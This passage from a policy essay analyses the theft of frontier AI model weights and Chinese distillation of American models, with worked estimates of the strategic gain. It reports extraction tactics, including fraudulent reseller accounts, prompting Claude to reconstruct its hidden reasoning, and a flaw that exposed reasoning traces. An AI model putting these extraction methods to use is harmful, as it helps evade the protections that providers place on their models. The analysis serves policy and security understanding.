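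The harm from a stolen model could extend beyond the state that took it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that now encourage companies to release their models safely.

### Many copies doing economic work

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates how much work a company's chips could do. It compares the number of tokens that AI models process in a day with the number that a human worker handles by reading, thinking and writing. Its summary says that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, although Epoch AI, which published the study, also gives a figure of 7 million. In either case, these workers could do only a narrow set of tasks.

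China could not add a workforce of that kind just by stealing a model, because the chips that ran it would have to stop running something else. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights. A model with 8 trillion would need roughly eight times as many chips per copy, although the ratio depends on how many weights each model uses for each token. Replacing Kimi with the stolen model would only be worthwhile if one copy did more work than eight copies of Kimi. That might be true for a hard engineering problem, but probably not for customer service.

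Chinese companies already ration their best models. When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it said the Pro version would cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Baptista reported for Reuters. A month later, ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* reported that the company was keeping a large discount on Pro. The price is therefore a poor measure of how scarce the chips were, but the company's statement is reasonable evidence that they were scarce.

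Chinese laboratories are good at getting more out of each chip. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method also adopted by Z.ai that reduces the computation and memory a model needs. But such methods are part of a model's design, so a thief would usually have to train the stolen model further before using them.

Sources disagree about whether anyone could profit from selling access to a stolen model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper about protecting weights during inference, says that a competitor could serve one at "negligible marginal cost" and eliminate the original provider's advantage. Banerjee thinks there would be little profit, because a state like Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and if the thief offered a model that OpenAI had not yet released, OpenAI could release it and undercut the thief.

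Banerjee is more convincing about the world market than about China's. American companies don't offer their services in China, and China's internet controls block them, so a thief selling there would not have to beat OpenAI's price. The thief would still risk discovery. Banerjee suggests that a laboratory could train a secret passphrase into its model and then try it on any suspicious product. A Chinese company with foreign customers would have a lot to lose if the passphrase worked. The safest economic use of a stolen model is therefore inside an organisation, which also limits the scale of that use.

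### Faster AI research

Internal models may be worth more to a rival laboratory than to any other user, because some help build the next model. The Cipher Brief describes models that automate AI research or produce training data as especially attractive targets.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a rough idea of how much a better model speeds up research. From reported gains in engineers' productivity, they calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. OpenAI gained about 8 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or a point a month. A stolen model eight months ahead of China's own would then raise productivity by a factor of

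$$1.09^8 \approx 2.$$

Doubling productivity would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list both experimental and inference compute as possible bottlenecks. If the pace rose only with the cube root of productivity, doubling productivity would make progress about 1.26 times as fast. The cube root is an invented figure, but in a country short of chips the pace is likely to rise less than productivity.

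Running copies of the stolen model would leave fewer chips for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best humans, a laboratory short of compute for experiments should run no copies. This is too strong for coding agents, which save engineers' time even if they have no good ideas, but it explains why research might speed up much less than the model's abilities suggest. According to the investor Tunguz's summary of figures OpenAI published in September 2026, OpenAI got about three times as many hours of work from a 40-fold increase in spending on compute.

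Chinese researchers may already use American models through accounts that break the companies' rules. For those who do, the gain from a stolen internal model would be its lead over the best public American model, which may be only two months by the time the copy is running. A gain of two points on the index would raise productivity by about 19%, before allowing for bottlenecks.

### Training from a stolen model

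A laboratory with the weights can also continue training them, and an American company has done this lawfully with a Chinese model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built its programming model from the published weights of Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained them further on a large amount of code, then had the model work through realistic programming tasks and rewarded good solutions. Moonshot AI said this was part of an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

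The result was far better at programming than one might expect from a system built on a two-month-old model. Cursor reported that it scored about as well as the best systems on public tests. Composer 2.5, which followed in May 2026 and also started from Kimi K2.5, rivalled GPT-5.5 at coding, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Kimi K2.5 had been roughly level with GPT-5 overall, so Cursor made about as much progress in coding in four months as OpenAI had made in eight.

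Cursor needed a lot of compute for this. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) says that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5. That would be almost six times what Moonshot used for the original model and, if Epoch's estimates are right, about half what OpenAI used for GPT-5. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia B300s, which American export controls keep from Chinese buyers. It also improved only one skill, programming, which is unusually easy to train because a computer can check much of the work.

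Improving a stolen American model in every respect would cost a Chinese laboratory more. If the model had several times as many weights as Kimi K2.5, each token of further training would probably cost several times as much. The laboratory would also be working at the frontier, so it could no longer save effort by following what American companies had already shown to work.

Distilling the stolen model, which means using it to teach a smaller one, takes less compute. The smaller model also needs less compute to run, which would partly make up for China's shortage of chips for economic work. The Cipher Brief calls this approach "take and transfer" and notes that DeepSeek has already transferred reasoning skills from its large R1 model into smaller ones.

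Generating the answers would be affordable. Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND research centre, said in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that inference with a large language model in 2024 usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At half a cent, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000. Running a large new model may cost many times more, but still little for a frontier laboratory.

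A thief with the weights can also see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains more information than the answer alone, and no company can cut off the thief's access. But a Chinese developer would have to run a stolen teacher on its own chips, whereas one that distils a model through an account uses the American company's chips to write the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts this as an advantage of distillation for Chinese developers because it frees their own chips for other work.

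### A worked example

How long the gain from a theft lasts depends on which of these uses works best. Suppose that China's best models are 6 months behind the best public American models, that American internal models are 3 months ahead of the public ones, and that Chinese laboratories release their models as soon as they finish them. Without a theft, both countries would improve at the same steady pace. China then steals the best American internal model once and takes 1 month to adapt it.

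The gap between the best models that exist was $L + a - c$, where $L$ is the public lead and $a$ and $c$ are the delays before release in the United States and China. If $d$ is the time it takes to adapt the stolen model, its value on the first day of use is

$$G = L + a - c - d = 6 + 3 - 0 - 1 = 8 \text{ months}.$$

Without the theft, China would have had to wait another 8 months for a model as good. When China obtains it, the stolen model is 1 month behind its laboratory's newest model and 2 months ahead of anything an American company sells.

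If China only uses the stolen model, its own models catch up with it after 8 months, and China is then where it would have been without the theft.

(b) If the model also makes Chinese research 1.25 times as fast, Chinese laboratories need $8/1.25 = 6.4$ months to make 8 months of progress. They therefore match the stolen model $8 - 6.4 = 1.6$ months earlier than they would have without it. After that, the model no longer speeds up their research, but they keep the 1.6-month gain.

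(c) If China can train the stolen model further at the American pace, it stays 8 months ahead of where it would have been without the theft and 1 month behind the best American internal model.

| Months after first use | (a) Model only used | (b) Research 1.25 times as fast | (c) Model trained further at the American pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8 |
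| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 24 | 0 | 1.6 | 8 |

The figures show how many months further ahead China's best available model is than it would have been without the theft. For the first 6.4 months, (a) and (b) are the same because the stolen model is still China's best.

With a different speed-up $m$, Chinese laboratories catch up after $G/m$ months and keep a gain of

$$G\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

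Research at 1.1 times the normal pace would leave a lasting gain of about three weeks, while twice the normal pace would leave 4 months. The formula is probably too generous, because a stolen model helps less and less as China's own models approach it. If the extra 25% faded in proportion to the remaining gap, catching up would take

$$\frac{8}{0.25}\ln 1.25 \approx 7.1 \text{ months},$$

and the lasting gain would be about 0.9 months.

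The example also shows why internal models are more valuable to steal than public ones. A stolen public model would be worth only 5 months on the first day, and China could already use that model through an account, although with safeguards and monitoring by the owner. If American laboratories began to hold their best models back for 9 months instead of 3, perhaps because they considered them too dangerous to release, the gap between the two countries' best models would stay at 9 months, and a stolen internal model would still be worth 8. But the stolen model would then be 8 months ahead of anything China could use through an account, instead of 2. Delaying release for safety therefore makes theft more attractive, at least until the laboratory's security improves to match.

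### How long would the gain last?

People who disagree about the value of stolen weights often seem to have different cases in mind. Sceptics argue that a stolen model soon goes out of date. Luisa Rodriguez raised this point when she interviewed Nevo, asking whether the next generation of models wouldn't soon surpass it. Everhem's *Why Chinas AI Theft is a Gift to the West*, an unsigned web essay, goes much further. It calls stolen weights "a snapshot of the past" and claims that the original developers would be two generations ahead before a thief had the model working.

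If China only uses the stolen model, the sceptics are right that it would gain nothing more after eight months. But the model would be worthless from the start only if adapting it took nine months. The essay gives no evidence that it would take that long, and Cursor released a model built on Kimi K2.5 within about two months, though with the developer's cooperation. Hackers could also do a lot with the model in eight months.

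Nevo answered Rodriguez that ageing matters for competition between countries, but that a theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also warns that a theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. None of the three cases gives China more than 8 months. China would gain two years only if the best American internal model were 25 months ahead of China's best model instead of 9, or if the stolen model led to much faster progress than in the example. A country with weaker laboratories than China's would not gain years either, since it can download the best Chinese models for free.

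This could change if the acceleration became self-sustaining, with better models speeding up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by 15%, compared with the 9% they estimate now. They think the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon. A month's lead could then be worth much more than it is today, and both the owner and the thief would have the model that speeds up research.

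Nevo worried more about misuse. If somebody can do something terrible with a model, he said, it makes no difference that the company has a better one a few months later. This argument holds even if the stolen model brings no lasting gain in research. It is stronger for dangers that defenders can't quickly remove, such as help with biological weapons, than for hacking, where they can fix at least some of the flaws. It also applies less to China, which has its own weapons programmes, than to whoever might get the model next.

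Banerjee thinks China could sell stolen weights to other states, perhaps for more than $100 million, but doubts they would be worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. His views on profit and research insights are consistent with China using the model for a while but gaining nothing lasting. He makes an exception for internal models that greatly speed up AI research. For example, he thinks a future model that made this research five times as fast would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader.

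If the stolen model sped up progress fivefold in the worked example, Chinese laboratories would catch up with it in 1.6 months and keep a gain of 6.4 months. Nothing suggests that a 2026 model could speed up progress that much. At 9% per point, even a fivefold rise in productivity would require a lead of about 19 points, or more than a year and a half at the recent rate, and progress would speed up by less than productivity. The American owner would also still have the same model, and more chips to run it on. Epoch AI argues that copying mainly helps a laboratory with less compute to catch up, and that only its own innovations give it a chance to overtake. Catching up would still make it easier to take the lead later.

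Lohn's argument that China has a growing motive to steal a model doesn't depend on lasting gains. A hacking service could find the theft worthwhile for what the model let it do in the first 2 months, before anyone could buy an equally good one. But Lohn also sees China's incentives as mixed, because American companies are racing to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. A better model is worth less to a country whose priority is getting its models widely used, especially if it distrusts foreign technology. A theft limited to hacking uses is therefore more plausible than a national effort to rebuild Chinese AI on American weights.

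In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, written in early 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers a future in which AI soon becomes powerful enough to transform the world. He expects laboratories to have at most RAND's third level of protection when their models first speed up the labour of AI research tenfold, so a state that wanted such a model could easily steal it. He thinks models that outperform the best human experts would be better guarded, but that China would probably get one of those too. He expects security to be good enough to prevent theft only for models far beyond that. He also thinks the United States would steal from Chinese companies if they were ahead and kept their models closed.

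In the worked example, one theft would not make the countries equal for long. If China used the model without training it further, the gap between the best models would return to 9 months. Greenblatt's prediction makes more sense if China steals repeatedly. If it took a new internal model every 4 months, its gain would fall from 8 months to 4 before each new copy raised it again, averaging 6. China would then get most of the benefit of further training without doing it. But Banerjee warns that a thief might have only one chance, because the laboratories would tighten their security after the first theft.

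According to Greenblatt, if both countries had the same models, the main differences would be compute, the time needed to adapt a model, and how well each side used it. He considers compute the most important, partly because the AI systems could help with the other two. With more than six times as much compute, the United States could run about six copies of a model for every copy China ran.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. By the same rule, a sixfold advantage would be worth about 9 to 19 months. The measured public lead is shorter, so either the rule overstates the value of compute or Chinese laboratories already make up some of the difference in other ways. Stealing weights would not relieve China's shortage of chips, so China probably could not keep training a stolen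 model at the American pace for long.

Greenblatt concludes that export controls are particularly important but must cover chips for inference as well as for large training runs, since a country that steals a model doesn't need to train it. Tighter controls would limit how many copies of the model China could use in its economy or its laboratories. They would do little to prevent China from using it for hacking, since a few hundred smuggled chips would be enough for that.

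## Does distillation make theft unnecessary?

Distillation is far easier than stealing weights. A Chinese company can buy access to an American model through a reseller, save the answers and train its own model on them. This helps it stay close behind the models that American companies sell. But the company still has to do a lot of expensive training, and it can't distil a model that a laboratory keeps to itself. Distillation can therefore replace theft for a developer that wants a competitive product, but not for a hacking unit that wants the strongest model.

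Some American officials call distillation the main reason that Chinese models are so close to American ones in capability. The accusations made in 2026 include good evidence that Chinese developers collected answers from American models on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much this improved their own models.

### Learning from answers

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. In the version of distillation that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the student's, training reduces

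$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v).$$

A customer of a closed model normally sees only the token $y$ that the teacher chose, so training can only reduce $-\log q(y)$. If the teacher gave "river" 60% and "stream" 35%, the customer sees "river" but not that "stream" was a good second choice. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore prefers to describe the current practice as training on synthetic data.

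Some of this work is public. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

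A teacher model can also help without writing answers for the student to copy. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from their training data, or to grade their own model's attempts at a task. This grading is most useful for tasks that are hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after being rewritten in another programming language.

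### Why reasoning traces are worth more

A student model can learn more from a reasoning model's intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, than from its answer. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 42, a student trained only on the answer has one or two tokens to learn from, and may learn to produce 42 without learning a method. A trace of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 predictions to learn from, including those where the teacher model backtracks after a mistake.

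Traces also reduce the computation needed for the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. A student that succeeds with probability $s$ needs on average $1/s$ attempts for each success. If it solves one problem in 1,000, it has to make about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. If training on traces first raised its success rate to one in ten, it would need about ten. These rates are invented, but a reduction of that kind would matter a lot to a developer short of chips.

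Many American developers hide the traces for this reason, but distillers still try to get them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. This produces a reconstruction, which may differ from the original steps but can still be good training material.

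Chinese military researchers are also interested in traces. Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs* says that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 60 papers. In them, he says, military-linked scientists tried to transfer the reasoning of Western models into smaller ones that they could run themselves. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* adds that some of the published research is about avoiding detection.

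### What distillation leaves out

A distiller never gets the teacher's weights. The student has its own architecture and weights, and it learns only the behaviour that the prompts bring out. It can't learn from a model that nobody outside the laboratory can query.

The developer also has to train the student with reinforcement learning, which mostly uses the student's own attempts. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, writes that distilled data mainly serves as a "cold start" and that the real leaps in ability come later, from reinforcement learning. He has first-hand knowledge of the practice because he works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. Generating the attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects, and a developer can't get them from somebody else's model. China's shortage of chips therefore limits distillation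 as well.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes Interconnects, thinks distillation is losing importance as reinforcement learning grows. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, from August 2026, he says distillation helps most when developers move into a new field, such as advanced physics, where they have no good examples of their own. He doubts developers get much from using expensive American models as graders, because grading is messy and the bills would be too high. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-model projects have had trouble using the newest models.

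Epoch AI's point that copying mainly helps a laboratory catch up also applies to distillation, but a student model can overtake its teacher. Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well. A student could also learn from several teachers and then improve through its own reinforcement learning. But copying answers doesn't by itself teach a student to solve problems that none of its teachers can solve, so a developer that wants to lead still needs its own advances.

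### Anthropic's count

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

Lambert estimated that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his range to each company.

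| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 | Agentic coding, use of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, and Lambert thinks its use of Claude would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Its share comes to less than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for one stage of the training of DeepSeek's R1. CNAS argues that the total, even divided among three companies, is far larger than that estimate, which is true if the total is divided equally. The volumes for Moonshot and MiniMax are larger than DeepSeek's. For comparison, the fully open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion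 tokens for a similar stage.

Not all of these tokens would have become training data. A developer might have Claude read a long document only to decide whether to keep it. The number of accounts is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 of them and mixing distillation requests with other customers' requests.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is specific, and other companies saw some of the same activity, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs.

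Anthropic also claimed that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on American models, but it gave no measurement of how much any Chinese model improved. The improvement can't be worked out from the number of exchanges, because training on some answers makes a model worse and a developer may discard many of the answers it collects.

Google reported in the same month that one campaign had sent its models over 100,000 prompts to extract their reasoning, but did not say who ran it. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and get around its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

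### From the White House memo to the House report

The American government made the same accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes him as saying the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricked models into exposing proprietary information. The number of accounts is close to Anthropic's figure, so the memo may partly repeat the companies' evidence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the charge could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing.

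Kratsios conceded that models made in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. If he is right, this complicates the American position, because a model that outperforms the one it was distilled from at some task must have gained part of that ability elsewhere.

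On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The advisory also listed which models each company had targeted. Z.ai, for example, had allegedly collected billions of tokens from the American models Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

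Intelligence agencies and the companies' logs can support those claims about how much distillation took place and who did it. The agencies went further when they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as CyberScoop quotes the advisory. To show that, they would have to compare distillation with everything else the companies do. They were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

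The agencies also objected, fairly, that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for its final training run left out the cost of the data it had gained by distillation.

A lab can collect another model's answers without gaining much from them, which may well have happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Caixin Global, the advisory accused Moonshot of taking a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, which came out in July. Lambert had argued in August that Fable 5 was too recent to have had much influence on K3.

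In October the security company Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process, which condenses a long session so that a model can continue it. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which might have made distillation cheaper. The finding shows that this was technically possible, but is not evidence that a Chinese company did it. It also suggests that leaving traces off the screen is not enough to hide them from customers.

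On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report. Finding 3 of the report attributes "much of" China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for documents and briefings. These companies can explain why they use Chinese models, but not how Moonshot or Alibaba trained them. The committees drew on classified briefings, talks with American AI developers and the September advisory for their account of the extraction. Finding 3 may therefore summarise earlier accusations more than it adds new evidence for them.

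In the same finding, American companies are blamed for supplying some of China's training data. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these as data-labelling firms, which pay people to write and mark examples. A Chinese developer cut off from Claude could buy more of this work, although Beren thinks human labour is slower and much more expensive.

### China's reply

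PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the April memo "pure slander". When American officials complained at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to an American official cited by The Straits Times. In September an embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's account of the charges or to other requests for comment.

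China is right that the technique is standard. Quanta Magazine recounts how developers distilled Google's language model BERT into a smaller one, DistilBERT, in 2019. The advisory accepts that distillation is legitimate in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But the Americans object to the fake accounts and the scale, which China's general defence of distillation doesn't address. Some Chinese developers also seem unsure what is allowed. They have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, according to a person familiar with the discussions who spoke to Reuters.

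Distillation without permission is mainly a breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their answers without permission, but distillation is not illegal in itself. It is unsettled whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets. CNAS thinks that using false credentials to get access may be fraud or a computer crime under American law, even if the training itself is legal. A Chinese specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

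Just Security also discusses the charge that American laboratories are hypocritical to complain about distillation, because they trained their own models on text taken from the internet, often without permission. That weakens their moral complaint but does not affect whether distillation helps China.

The accusers have money at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry that imitations will undercut them on price and take their customers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips, and its February post presented distillation as another reason for them. If Chinese companies had caught up by their own ingenuity, the controls would look less effective.

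Their opponents have money at stake too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse normal model development with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips, Meta gives models away, and Microsoft hosts some of the accused companies' models for its customers.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

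Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many months distillation has taken off the US lead. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects concluded in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in the later stages of Chinese training, and that its effect would be hard to express as a time gap.

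A proper test of distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without answers from American models. CNAS, which argues for strong action against distillation, concedes that outsiders have neither the models nor the data for this, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well in science and coding and worse on abstract puzzles, which could be because they distilled the skills that are easiest to copy or because their developers concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

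The history of the gap does not settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Comparing the gap before and after late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began, would not isolate the effect of distillation, because reasoning models appeared and American chip controls changed at about the same time. Even if the gap had held steady, distillation could have had a large effect, because the gap might otherwise have widened.

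CNAS also argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for well-funded companies to distil on this scale if it weren't worthwhile. The fact that they do it shows that they expect some benefit, but the benefit need not be large. At Nevo's 2024 figure of half a cent per 1,000 tokens, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would have cost $750,000 to $2 million. Even at ten times that price, a small improvement to one model could justify the expense.

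Given the low price, a distiller probably saves less by not running the teacher on its own chips than it does on research. A good answer from Claude reflects years of Anthropic's work on training, and a company that imitates it may skip some of the experiments behind it. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that start-ups rely on distillation more than large groups, which can use data from their other businesses. In June, however, Anthropic accused Alibaba, one of the largest groups, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

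Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time, especially in agentic work and coding, but they would probably be strong competitors without it. Once one company has distilled an American model and published the resulting model's weights, its Chinese rivals can also learn from that new model without using Claude or GPT.

### When the best models are not for sale

If distillation is a cheap alternative to theft, preventing it should make theft more attractive. Laboratories can restrict distillation with increasingly strict measures, such as hiding reasoning traces, offering a model only inside their own products, limiting it to selected customers, or keeping it internal. The advisory recommends the subtler method of secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it.

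The worked example in the last section gives an idea of the effect. The best American internal model was 9 months ahead of China's best model, and a stolen copy was worth 8 months after one month of adaptation. Suppose that losing access to American answers slowed Chinese developers enough to add 2 months to the gap. The stolen copy would then be worth

$$9 + 2 - 1 = 10 \text{ months}.$$

The 2-month figure is invented, but an effective restriction makes the restricted model more valuable to steal, because there is no other way to use it and because China's own models fall further behind.

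Restricting access to a model makes it harder to distil secretly. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview got in through a contractor, and a spy could do the same to search for software flaws, but distillation needs far more traffic. Anthropic's February figures come to nearly 700 exchanges per account across 24,000 accounts. Millions of repetitive requests would be much harder to hide when only about 50 organisations have access.

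But the companies that distil models are not necessarily the ones who would steal them. MiniMax can rent accounts from a reseller, but it probably can't break into Anthropic's best-guarded systems, and it would risk its foreign business if anyone proved that it was running a stolen model. An intelligence service would have to steal the weights and then decide whom to trust with the copy. Closing accounts therefore won't lead every company that distils to attempt theft. The risk of theft would rise more if Beijing came to see obtaining a restricted model as a national priority, and the advisory's cautious wording on the government's role is no evidence that Beijing already does.

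Restricting a model also makes it easier to guard, because fewer people need access to it and the laboratory can set tighter upload limits. The danger of theft is greatest when a laboratory withholds a model from the public but keeps the weights on the same systems as before.

How long the extra motive lasts depends on how soon China can build a similar model. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September 2026 report by an unnamed American developer that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could write complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. Anthropic had never offered Mythos to the public, so Z.ai had no ordinary way to distil it, although it could have learned from other strong models released in the meantime. If the comparison is fair, a thief who took Mythos in April would have had this one skill about five months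 before anyone who waited to download Z.ai's model.

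## How would a theft, or the fear of one, change the rivalry?

How the two governments react to a few months of extra capability might matter more than the capability itself. People who worry about theft predict that it would leave the leader no time to be careful and make racing ahead self-defeating. They also expect fear of theft to push laboratories into secrecy and government control, and they expect states that can't steal to turn to sabotage. No such theft is on record, so the evidence consists of scenarios, small polls and reasoning about incentives.

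### Time to be careful

A laboratory that is well ahead can use part of its lead to take precautions. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, giving selected partners time to fix their software before Z.ai reportedly reached a similar level of skill about five months later. An early theft would have removed most of that time.

In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with or close behind American ones, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind.

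How much of the American lead a theft would remove depends on whether the thief can build on the stolen model. In the worked example from the section on what China would gain, the best American internal model is 9 months ahead of China's own best, and China starts using a stolen copy that is 1 month behind the American frontier. Suppose American laboratories stop all progress that day to run safety tests.

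| What China does | Months until China draws level |
|---|---|
| Steals nothing | 9 |
| Only uses the stolen model | 9 |
| Uses it to make research 1.25 times as fast | 7.4 |
| Trains it further at the American pace | 1 |

If China only uses the copy, its own laboratories still have to make 9 months of progress, so the theft does not shorten the time the Americans can pause. If its research speeds up, China needs 6.4 months to match the stolen model and another month to match the American one. The pause becomes very dangerous only if China can keep improving the copy, which its shortage of chips would make difficult.

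News that China had stolen the best American model could push the US government to rush AI development, even if the copy brought China no closer to overtaking the United States. Officials would learn that China had something almost as good as the best American model, and anyone who wanted a pause would have to explain why that wasn't an emergency.

A leader also may not use its extra time to be cautious. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and a rival a few months behind creates much the same pressure whether it is American or Chinese. The handling of Mythos shows that a company will sometimes wait, but it is only one case.

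Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind and cheap enough to win a growing share of the world market. Anthropic wants the longer lead and would profit from facing less Chinese competition. Its requests cover chips, distillation and American AI exports, but not weight theft. This is a gap in its argument, because a longer lead would make a stolen model more valuable. With the delays in the worked example, a public lead of 12 to 24 months would make a stolen internal model worth 14 to 26 months on its first day of use, compared with 8 months in the original example.

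### Racing when the results leak

If China will take whatever American laboratories build, money spent on going faster also speeds up China. Let $x$ be the number of months by which extra effort brings forward the best American model, and $s$ the share of that gain that reaches China through theft. The American lead then grows by

$$(1-s)x,$$

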